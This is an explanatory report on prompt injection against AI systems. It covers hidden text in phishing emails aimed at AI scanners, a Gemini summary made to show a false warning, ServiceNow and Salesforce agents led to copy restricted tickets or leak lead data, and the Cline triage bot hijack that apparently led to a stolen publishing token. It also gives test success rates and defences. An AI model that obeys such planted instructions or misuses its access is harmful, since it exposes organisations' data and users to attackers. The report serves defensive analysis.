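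In August 2025, a security analyst named Anurag described a phishing email that combined a password expiry notice with hidden text. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* treats this text as an attempt to confuse AI-based defences. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, calls it only a possible injection.

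The intent is clearer in an email sent on 6 September 2025 and analysed by the security company StrongestLayer. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the message posed as a Booking.com invoice and carried a malicious attachment. A hidden block contained irrelevant comments in several languages, a ready-made assessment describing the message as a low-risk invoice, and an instruction to classify it as benign. SC Media does not report that any scanner accepted the message because of this text.

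Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a more puzzling case. Their employer, the email security company Sublime, found a phishing campaign whose messages contained imitation browser data, written partly in the voice of an AI assistant. The text sits below a long blank space and contains no request for a verdict. Scholten and Filar believe it was meant to draw a security model's attention away from the phishing link, but they also suggest that part of it could be a tracking mark. It might also be left over from an AI tool the sender had used. Sublime's system flagged the messages partly because of the strange text.

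### Padding instead of commands

Phishing emails rarely use commands. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime, reported that commands account for less than 1% of the injections the company sees. Far more often, the sender hides a large amount of harmless text, hoping to make the message as a whole look innocent. One fake cloud storage notice contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter. A fake health insurance message contained a passage from a romance novel.

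Data injection is the most common attack in advertisements and emails, as it is in résumés, and training a model to ignore instructions would do just as little to stop it. Spammers were padding messages with innocent words long before language models read email.

Neither of the two examples got past Sublime's system. Wescott told IT Brew that the company had seen a few dozen distinct cases in a single week, but said, "We did not see it work". These results cover only one vendor's filter, and senders may keep using the method because it works on others.

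The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text. According to the entry's machine-written summary, AI defences fail to detect these emails effectively. However, the summary doesn't state how many reached an inbox, and Barracuda evidently recognised the ones it counted.

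Such counts can be misleading, as Microsoft (2026) found. Its researchers wrote a search rule for emails containing certain invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions from people but not from models. Early versions kept flagging messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain these characters. On 9 February 2026, the number of daily matches jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million.

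Senders of fake business loan offers put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. This one campaign made up about 96% of the volume flagged as possible prompt injection, but the sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI. Anyone who had counted the matches without reading the messages would have wrongly reported millions of injected emails a day.

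More than 99% of the messages triggered other protections in Microsoft's filter, such as checks on the sender's reputation. On the busiest day, which had about 2.37 million messages, as many as 23,000 could still have triggered none of these protections. Microsoft doesn't say how many messages reached recipients.

### How often injected text changes the label in tests

Real cases rarely show what a filter decided, so success rates have to come from experiments. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested models that classify phishing websites, a task close to email screening. They built 2,000 fake login pages for ten brands, each with one of 25 messages in one of eight locations. Without the messages, all four models labelled every page correctly. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to return a valid phishing label, including when it refused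 or produced broken output.

They then altered each of 25 real phishing pages in nine ways. The table shows the success rates with a minimal prompt and with a detailed one that explained what to inspect.

| Model | Built pages, minimal prompt | Built pages, detailed prompt | Real pages, minimal prompt | Real pages, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 43.6% |
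| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 45.3% |

The test on real pages used fewer techniques but included the most effective one, so its higher rates for GPT-5 don't mean that real pages are harder to judge. That technique was to claim falsely that the page was harmless, for instance because it belonged to a training exercise. With the minimal prompt, it worked in 58.3% of cases on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast. Attacks also worked in short fields, and text in the web address alone succeeded in 20.0% of tests on GPT-5.

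These models are from 2025, and the prompt makes a large difference. With a fuller set of defences, GPT-5's rate on the built pages fell to 0.3%, but Llama 4 Maverick's was still 61.7%.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems by giving the same attacks to eight automated judges. One was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text. Forged input fields never got a harmful request past Jev when it had a clear list of hazards to check. When Jev had to recognise phishing emails, which requires weighing several clues, the same forgeries made it pass 19% to 29% of the emails it had previously flagged.

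The forgeries worked when they contained a verdict on the content, such as a notice that another moderation service had already cleared it, but not when they only claimed authority. The scam page's false verdict from a compliance team and the fake invoice's ready-made risk assessment are both of this kind, so they may work better than a bare command.

Jev's ordinary mistakes matter even more. It missed 38% of the phishing emails without any attack. The most effective forgery would raise the total to

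38% + 0.29 × 62% ≈ 56%

so about two thirds of the phishing that got through would have done so without an injection.

### A false warning in Gemini's summary

An email with harmless visible text can also do damage through the model's output. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for flaws in generative AI. The email contained an invisible instruction. When the recipient asked Gemini in Gmail for a summary, the summary ended with a false warning that the recipient's password had been compromised and a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect, and the warning seemed to come from Google.

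A journalist repeated the test for Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* and got Gemini to include a link to a phishing site. These demonstrations show that the method worked in July 2025, but neither account gives a success rate over repeated trials.

Google told Kovacs that it had seen no evidence of attackers using this specific method and was strengthening its defences (*Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google had also updated its models to recognise such prompts and block phishing links. Because Google runs Gmail, it is better placed than most to notice real attacks, but its statement covers only one method at one point in time. Tom's Guide also reported that Google had seen no evidence of such attacks,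 although its headline said Gemini had been exploited.

Google no longer presents indirect prompt injection as a problem that an update can fix. Gavish (2026) writes for the company's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

The Gmail demonstration depended on a person asking for a summary of one message. A helpdesk that summarises every incoming email does so without anyone asking. A Gmail user can also open the original and see that it contains no warning, but an employee who works through a queue of summaries may never look at the original emails.

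## Support tickets and sales enquiries read later by an employee's agent

The false warning in Gemini's summary could do harm only if a person believed it, but an agent can do harm itself because it can query a database or send an email. Companies now sell agents that work in the databases where businesses keep support tickets and sales enquiries. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with little or no access to ServiceNow or Salesforce, two platforms with such agents, could leave text there that later made an agent misuse an employee's access.

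Both cases are demonstrations by firms that sell protection for agents. The researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, and nothing was stolen from a real company.

### One ticket and two agents

Companies use ServiceNow to manage IT support, among other things, and Now Assist is its set of AI features. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, published two ready-made Now Assist agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and summarises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update records in any table of tasks, including tickets. Costello also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's.

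Costello opened a ticket as this user and put an instruction in its description to copy the contents of somebody else's ticket into the new one. Nothing happened until the administrator asked the summarising agent to deal with the new ticket. That agent could not change records, so it enlisted the record-editing agent, which read the restricted ticket and wrote its contents into the new ticket's description. The ordinary user could then read them by opening their own ticket.

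ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. One example can't show how often that protection fails, but it is enough to conclude that an organisation shouldn't rely on it alone. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, on a system with email set up, to send information out of the company.

### How the agents found each other

Now Assist agents can pass work to each other even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. AppOmni calls this *agent discovery*. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for another suitable agent. It considers only agents on the same team that are marked "discoverable", and the underlying model must support the feature.

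All these conditions hold by default. Both models that customers could choose supported discovery, publishing an agent marks it as discoverable, and agents on the same channel automatically form a team. An organisation that publishes a harmless summariser and a powerful record editor to the same channel therefore connects them, often without realising it.

The permissions also came from a default. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) explains that an agent normally runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity of whoever started it. Access control lists determine who may start an agent, but not what the agent may do afterwards. When one agent starts another, the platform checks the second against the identity the first is running under.

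In Costello's test, the administrator passed the first check, and the administrator's identity was then carried down the chain. Each check correctly confirmed that an administrator could do these things, but none verified who had written the instruction.

ServiceNow offers two ways to change whose permissions apply. Role masking limits which of the user's roles an agent can use. It could have stopped an agent from making someone an administrator, but probably not from copying a ticket, because reading and updating tickets is the record editor's job. The other is an "AI user", a fixed identity with its own roles. An AI user with few roles would limit the damage, but ServiceNow suggests the option for agents that need more access than the person who starts them, and injected instructions could use that extra access too.

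### A default that works as intended

ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. Their disagreement is mostly about who should address the risk.

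ServiceNow's position is defensible, since customers may want agents that can hand on work, and administrators can change every setting involved. Costello also found that the attack succeeds only when an agent's tools can run without approval, and listed tool configuration among the causes, alongside the defaults. However, better documentation doesn't help administrators who never read it, and the defaults still apply unless they change them. A summarising agent's ability to call a record-editing agent should probably be off by default.

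The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, classes AppOmni's finding as risk research rather than an incident. It found no published third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents, so there is little public evidence of how they would respond to other wordings of the injected prompt.

### Supervised execution

In *supervised execution*, the platform asks a person to approve a tool's action before the tool carries it out. Costello recommends it for any tool that can create, read, update or delete records, or send email. With it enabled, an administrator who had asked for a summary would have seen a request to replace one ticket's description with the contents of another, and could easily have spotted the mismatch.

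Supervision works well here because summarising a ticket doesn't require changing records, so a request to change one is suspicious. It works less well when changes are part of the job. If an agent updates 5,000 tickets a day and each approval takes ten seconds, approving them all takes nearly 14 hours a day. Most requests would look alike, and a tired employee would soon approve them without reading them.

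ServiceNow has a setting that removes both the work of supervising agents and the protection that supervision provides. When it is on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously, including those the organisation had marked for supervision. The Hacker News lists turning this setting off among the recommended measures, but it is off by default, so the advice matters only to organisations that have turned it on.

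It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that a task rarely needs. An organisation can also leave the action to an employee altogether. Salesforce's security team uses an agent to triage vulnerability reports. Salesforce says that the agent gives its analysis and recommendations to analysts in Slack, and that a person stays involved. An injected report could still distort a recommendation, but an analyst would have to accept it before anything happened.

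### Separate teams

Costello's other main recommendation is to divide agents into small teams, each with only the agents that a particular task needs. In a team of *n* agents that can all call one another, there are

*n*(*n* − 1)

possible handovers. Twelve agents in one team have 132. The same twelve in four teams of three have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, which an administrator could realistically check one by one.

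The number of handovers matters less than which agents they connect. If the summariser is alone on its team, it has no other agent to pass tasks to, and the demonstration fails. If the organisation wants tickets updated automatically and so puts an agent that does this on the same team, the copying could still work, although role changes and emails might not. Costello accepts that some risk remains after separation, limited to what the agents on a team can do.

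AppOmni also recommends watching for tool use that doesn't fit the original task. It sells a product that does this, but the idea is sound. A check that flags a record update during a summary task doesn't depend on whether the ticket's wording looks suspicious, so an attacker can't avoid it simply by rewording the ticket.

### A sales enquiry that waits for an employee

The attacker in the ServiceNow case needed an account, but anyone with a web browser could have submitted the text in the Salesforce case, which Noma Security named *ForcedLeak*. Salesforce sells a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a company's customers and possible customers, or *leads*. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website and saves each enquiry as a lead. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, can then help employees deal with the leads.

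*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum repost of Noma's full report. Noma's researchers put their text in the form's description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words. The other fields they considered accepted only 40 or 80 characters. Few genuine enquiries run to 7,000 words, so a lower limit would have inconvenienced few customers, but the tests on phishing pages showed that short fields are not safe either.

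The text mixed harmless questions with a request for the email addresses of other leads. It stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then looked up the addresses and included them in its reply in a way that sent them to the researchers' server.

The employee's request matters more than most accounts of the case suggest. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. Noma describes this as a standard business request, and a busy salesperson might write something like it. But it can also lead the agent to treat whatever the lead wrote as a list of tasks. Noma reports no test in which the employee asked only for a summary, so the demonstration doesn't show that opening any lead with Agentforce would have leaked data.

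Noma's explanation that the model could not distinguish data from instructions is a little too simple, because the employee had told the agent to answer questions in the data. A careful human assistant would have answered the harmless questions but been suspicious of a stranger's request for other customers' addresses.

Noma also saw a warning sign when the agent answered a general knowledge question unrelated to sales. But keeping the agent on topic would probably not have prevented the leak, because a question about leads and their email addresses is on topic for a sales agent.

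### The expired domain

When a web page includes an image from another server, the browser requests it automatically, and the image's address can contain extra text. Whoever runs that server can read the text in its logs. An agent's reply that includes such an image can therefore carry data out of a company without anyone clicking anything.

Salesforce defended against this with a list of domains from which its pages could load images. One domain on the list had expired, so Noma was able to buy it for $5, and browsers still trusted it.

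Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, gives the dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Noma reports the flaw to Salesforce |
| 31 July | Salesforce acknowledges the report |
| 8 September | Salesforce begins to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents |
| 25 September | Noma publishes its findings |

The fix took 42 days, and Noma waited another 17 before publishing. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain.

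The Hacker News (2025) report on ForcedLeak quotes a Salesforce alert that presents the new list as a further layer of defence "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce evidently expects some injections to succeed and wants to keep the data from leaving when they do. A spokesperson told reporters that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area", but the company declined to say whether anyone had abused the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes only what an attacker could have done, although its headline suggests a real theft.

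The new list also needs upkeep. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed or risk disruption. People rushing to restore a broken feature may add entries that are too broad. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with one of the detectors tested on résumés, warns against entries that cover any site where strangers can post content. It also advises blocking images from a domain unless the organisation needs them.

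### The same form with other ways out

Noma wrote that getting data out "would have been impossible" without a way around the list of image domains, but that was true only of the method Noma used. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that text in a public lead form had again made an Agentforce agent give away lead data, this time by email. Capsule Security found the flaw and named it PipeLeak. Claw Times reports that Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for emails that agents send, which is supervised execution for a single kind of action.

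In September 2026, Zenity Labs published another set of weaknesses, called SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that they exposed CRM data through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numeric addresses. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, an article for a Japanese security site, adds that the attack began in the Web-to-Lead form and could also post phishing messages to Slack, and that Salesforce has fixed the weaknesses.

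*Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) says that the instruction in the SalesBleed attack took effect only when an employee asked the AI to process the record. The employee didn't have to click on a link, but the term "zero-click", which reports use for the attack, can give the impression that employees play no part in it.

Within a year, researchers used the same kind of form to extract data through images, email and DNS. Itay Ravia of the security group Aim Labs had predicted in The Hacker News that more flaws like ForcedLeak would turn up in popular agents. Blocking each of these channels as somebody finds it is worthwhile, but attackers can still submit instructions through the form, and a company can't prevent that without giving up the form, because its purpose is to collect text from strangers.

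In *ForcedLeak*, Willison calls the original flaw a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The ServiceNow demonstration suggests interpreting "a way to send data out" broadly, because the attacker could read the data in their own ticket without it having to leave the platform. A list of trusted web addresses would not have stopped that attack.

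### The confused deputy

In both demonstrations, the agent was a confused deputy because it used its authority for someone who had none. David C applies the term to language models in general. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and staff had given it permission to write to its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

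Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both its user and its own permission, and "no way to keep them apart". It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and its own permission only for the statistics.

| | Compiler at Tymshare | ServiceNow agents | Agentforce agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | Translate a program | Summarise a ticket | Answer an enquiry |
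| Who misled it | A user of the compiler | A user who could create tickets but not read other people's | Anyone who could fill in the form |
| Authority it misused | Its own permission to write to its directory | The administrator's permissions | Access to the company's leads |
| Result | Lost billing data | A restricted ticket copied into the attacker's | Other leads' email addresses sent out |

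Hardy also points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when its developers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an additional permission for an unrelated reason. Similarly, the ServiceNow summariser could do little harm on its own, but it became dangerous when a record editor joined the same channel.

An obvious remedy is to take account of who wrote the text. Let *A*(*u*) be the set of actions that person *u* may carry out. By default, the ServiceNow agents could do anything in *A*(administrator). After reading a ticket, they could instead be limited to

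*A*(administrator) ∩ *A*(author of the ticket)

which contains only the actions that both people may carry out. The author could not read the restricted ticket, so the copying would have failed. But a stranger who fills in a public form has no permissions in the CRM at all. The intersection would be empty, and the agent could not even look up which salesperson covers the stranger's region.

Hardy proposed tying authority to the task through *capabilities*, unforgeable references that each identify a thing and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would never look up a file by name using whatever authority it had. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes capabilities for AI agents too, and OpenAI similarly advises companies to limit an agent's authority to the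 task at hand and assume that what it reads is untrusted.

For a ticket summary, the software could limit the agent to one ticket and one summary field before the model reads the customer's text. An instruction to open another ticket would then fail, however persuasive it was. This is harder for a request such as "deal with today's leads", because nobody knows in advance which records the agent will need. Capabilities restrict only what an agent can reach, so the summary could still be wrong, as it could if it came from a quarantined model, which has no tools.

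The comparison with Hardy's compiler is also limited. Developers can fix a compiler because they know which input is a file name, but a language model is inherently confusable, as David C argues.

### An employee's request or a scheduled job

In both demonstrations, an employee's request triggered the stored injection. A batch pipeline would instead start the agent on a schedule or whenever a new record arrived. Neither AppOmni nor Noma reports testing this setup, and the results may differ.

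A job that processes every lead would be sure to reach the attacker's lead, while an employee might never ask an agent about it. But the operator writes the job's prompt in advance and can keep it narrow. A prompt that asks for one label from a fixed list gives stored text much less room to influence the result than an employee's request to answer a stranger's questions.

The permissions would also change. ServiceNow notes that agents with automatic triggers run in a system session instead of under a user's identity, although role masking still applies. The organisation's setup therefore determines whether such an agent can do more or less than an administrator's agent. Without an employee's name in the audit log, it may also be harder to tell why the agent was looking at a restricted ticket.

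The change weakens supervised execution most. The administrator in Costello's demonstration was at the keyboard and knew that the task was a summary. In an overnight run, either an approval request waits until morning in a queue with hundreds of others, or the organisation lets the tools run without approval to avoid the delay. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* gives "copilot" as the default mode for workflows with several agents. The name suggests a person working alongside the agents, but an unattended job has no such person. In the Cline incident, the arrival of a bug report was enough to start the agent.

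## Bug reports sorted by an agent: the Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, which is usually a bug report. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a job that used Claude Opus 4.5 to sort every new issue and write a first reply. Eight weeks later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Unlike the ServiceNow and Salesforce demonstrations, this was a real intrusion, and it probably began with a prompt injection.

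### What the sorting job could do

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan describes the design error. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run commands, change files and browse the web, although it only needed to label issues and reply to them.

The developers had restricted the job's access to GitHub, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's API. As Willison (2026) notes in *6th March 2026*, the job could not reach the credentials for publishing Cline, which should have limited the damage. But it shared storage for reusable build files with the nightly job that publishes test versions. Code running in the sorting job could leave altered files there for the nightly job to load, and the nightly job's credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

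This makes it a second-order injection, although the second component was ordinary build software rather than another model. Unlike the ServiceNow agents, which misused an administrator's privileges, Cline's agent had few privileges, but it could write to storage that a more privileged job trusted.

Khan tested the flaw in a copy of the repository, with only a small change to the logging, and the agent followed the instructions in the injected title in every attempt. Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were.

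### From private report to unauthorised release

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses an archive of public GitHub activity to reconstruct what happened before the flaw became public. The table combines its dates with Khan's and those in Cline's security advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV reproduces as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
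| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens a hostile issue in Cline's repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the sorting job about 30 minutes later |
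| 10 February | An anonymous email tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Version 2.3.0 appears on npm, the public registry from which developers install the program |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated, seven minutes after publishing a clean version |

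The hostile issue came 12 days before Khan's article, so the article did not prompt it. Bargury thinks the issue's author copied the method from Khan's test repository. Khan had used this copy to avoid experimenting on Cline's own repository, but anyone could see the test issues in it at the time. By 28 January, Cline had had the private report for nearly four weeks. It later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

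Removing the job did not revoke any credentials that might already have been stolen. On 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Two days later, it told Khan that it had checked every release since December, found none that was unauthorised, and saw no need for users to do anything. The audit may have been accurate, but checking past releases can't reveal a stolen token that nobody has used yet. Testing whether the exposed token still worked would have been a better check, especially after the anonymous email.

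### What version 2.3.0 contained

The intruder made one change to the package, adding a script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and open files on a user's computer. The Cline program itself was identical to the previous release, and Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

Cline's advisory rates the incident's severity as "low". Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, considers it more serious because OpenClaw can run as a permanent background service and give an attacker lasting access to a machine. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that this release neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack was more like a prank. Most of Likhith's warning is about what OpenClaw can do rather than what this package did, so "low" seems fair for the harm done. But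 it understates the risk, since whoever held the token could have published anything under Cline's name.

Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but it stayed up for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. That is roughly the program's normal traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, which works out at

418,545 / 30 × 8/24 ≈ 4,650

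in an average eight hours. The number of affected computers is less certain, because automated systems also download packages and one machine can do so repeatedly. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### How certain is the route?

Cline has confirmed that somebody used one of its npm tokens to publish version 2.3.0. Khan's tests show that an outsider could take over the sorting job, at least in a copy. The archived title of the 28 January issue shows that a stranger tried much the same thing on the real repository.

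Nobody has publicly shown that this attempt worked. The stranger closed the issue about five minutes after opening it, which could mean the attempt had succeeded or the stranger had given up. Bargury could not recover the script that the agent would have run. The nightly failures that began three days later show a sign that Khan associates with a tool for tampering with shared build storage, which Khan had written and published. The failures are good evidence of tampering, but not of how the intruder got in. Khan called the sorting job the "most obvious path" but said the entry route was unclear.

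The sorting job is still the best explanation. The attempt came shortly before the failures, which affected jobs that held publishing credentials. A log of the sorting job's run on 28 January might settle the matter, but neither Khan nor Bargury cites one.

The link between the hostile issue and the release on 17 February is weaker. A draft in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of Bargury's investigation, leaves open whether the same account published the package or a third party had obtained the token. The version Bargury published the next day attributes both the issue and the release to the account with high confidence, but adds no direct evidence connecting the account to the release. Bargury also believes the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, because it had tried a different attack on a test repository where the company New Relic invited such attempts. That would fit the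 harmless payload, but it doesn't explain why the person would wait nearly three weeks and then install software on strangers' computers.

Other accounts vary in certainty. Bargury's first note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, already called the entry route "confirmed". The Hacker News wrote that it was unclear who was behind the breach, then that Khan's attack sequence was "exactly what happened". *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company Snyk, says the intruder exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but Cline had removed the sorting job by then, so any theft through it must have happened earlier. The most accurate wording is in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, which says the intruder "reportedly" exploited the sorting job.

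Cline's public statements focus on the token. The advisory doesn't explain how the intruder obtained it, and the opening of the company's post-mortem, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also focuses on the token. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites the post-mortem for an attack that runs from prompt injection to stolen credentials, so Cline may accept that likely route elsewhere in the post-mortem. In its emails to Khan, the company agreed that the job's design "required hardening" but pointed out that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. Anyone with the token, however, could publish directly to npm without that approval.

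### Which single change would have been enough

The attack needed every step to succeed, so any one of these changes would have stopped the unauthorised release, assuming that the intruder did enter through the sorting job.

| Change | What it would have prevented | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent no tools for running commands or changing files | A stranger's code running in the sorting job | Wrong labels and misleading replies |
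| Let only trusted users trigger the job | Strangers reaching the agent | No automatic sorting for most people who report bugs |
| Keep shared build storage out of release jobs | Tampering that spreads from sorting to publishing | A hijacked sorting job and a stolen Anthropic key |
| Use a separate package and credentials for nightly versions | Theft of a credential that works for ordinary releases | Tampered nightly versions |
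| Revoke the right token on 9 February | Use of the stolen token on 17 February | The theft, and any misuse before 9 February |
| Accept releases only from the build system | Publishing with a stolen token from elsewhere | Tampering inside the build system |

Revoking the right token or refusing releases from outside the build system would have worked however the intruder obtained the token. Removing tools from the agent would have helped only if the intruder got in through the sorting job. That change should still come first, because the job works just as well without those tools. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls that sorting requires.

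The last change in the table was already partly in place. npm supports *trusted publishing*, in which the build system proves its identity with a short-lived credential for each release. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases of Cline used it, although that is hard to reconcile with Khan's account of a nightly job that relied on a long-lived token. Plate points out that Cline had apparently not turned off the older method of publishing with long-lived tokens, so the stolen token still worked. StepSecurity recognised the release as suspicious partly because it lacked proof of origin.

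Snyk also advises developers never to paste issue titles or other outsiders' text directly into an agent's prompt. This would not have been enough here, because an agent that sorts bug reports has to read them, and a hostile title can influence the agent just as well when the agent fetches it with a tool.

### Would a newer model have refused?

Isbarov and colleagues tested such attacks by running real automated jobs in temporary repositories. When the hostile text was in an issue or a proposed code change, six of the nine models resisted every attack. These six included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to the same generation as the model Cline used. But Opus 4.5 obeyed Khan's title every time. The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacks differed in wording and goals. Still, a developer who had seen only the first result might have considered Cline's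 job safe.

The researchers ran each attack five times, and they warn that an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%. An attacker could easily try again by opening another bug report, since each new report immediately started Cline's job.

Resistance also depended on where the text appeared. Some coding agents treat certain files in a repository as guidance from its owners. When Isbarov and colleagues put their instructions into such a file as part of an outsider's proposed change, seven of the nine models followed them in both attacks tested, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. A bug report can't add a file to a repository by itself, but an operator who uses the same agent for bug reports and code changes has to consider attacks through either one.

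Restricting the agent's tools had a more predictable effect. Of nine attacks that succeeded against undefended code-review jobs, four failed once the agent could no longer run commands, including all those aimed at stealing credentials. Of the five that still worked, four made the agent give a wrong verdict on the code and one ran up the bill for the model. The restriction also broke one of five ordinary tasks because it needed to run commands, which sorting bug reports does not require.

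### Similar jobs in other repositories

Cline's design was not unusual. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 automated jobs in 10,792 repositories for places where outsiders' text could influence an AI component. Their software flagged 519 cases, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, or about one for every 27 jobs. Of those 496, 343 were previously unknown. They also examined 1,033 ready-made components for building such jobs, and only 21 had an explicit setting for who may start them.

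Not all of those 496 cases could lead to an incident as serious as Cline's. The researchers' definition covers everything from a wrong label to running commands, and the harm depends on what each job can access. One of their examples is adapted from a job in OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent. Anyone could trigger that job too, and the issue's title and text went into the prompt. A second job then read the suggested labels from the agent's answer and applied them. An outsider who misled the agent could therefore influence the second job without giving it an instruction directly.

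Wang and colleagues reported 187 of the unknown cases to the repositories' maintainers. They had received 26 replies when they published, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

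## Model outputs that are stored and read again

In the job adapted from OpenAI's Codex repository, an agent suggested labels for a bug report, and a second program applied them without needing to read the report. In many batch pipelines, a model similarly reads a customer's text and writes a summary, label or extracted field into a table, and later software reads only the table.

### How an output loses its origin

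A customer's message usually arrives in a field known to contain what the customer wrote. The model's summary of it goes into a column that the company's software writes, next to the account number and the date. If the summary states that the customer is owed a refund, a later reader can't tell whether that came from the company's records or from the customer.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied this loss of source information in agents that save notes in one session and read them in another. In their example, a web page recommends resuming a workflow, and the agent's note records it as the user's own workflow. They tested notes written by six small open-weight models. On one set of hostile cases, 96% to 100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history or an approved procedure. The instructions for writing the notes did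 not require the models to track sources, but ordinary instructions for summarising tickets don't either.

When a model rewrites text for storage, it can drop signs of doubt along with the source. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a passing remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to admin. Both rewrote it as an established fact every time, while a control that stored the conversation word for word never did. In a separate test, five models decided on access requests after reading a false statement about Alice's role. They wrongly approved 81% of the requests when told flatly that Alice was an admin, but between 0% and 40% when "probably" was added. Naming a source made little difference for most of the models.

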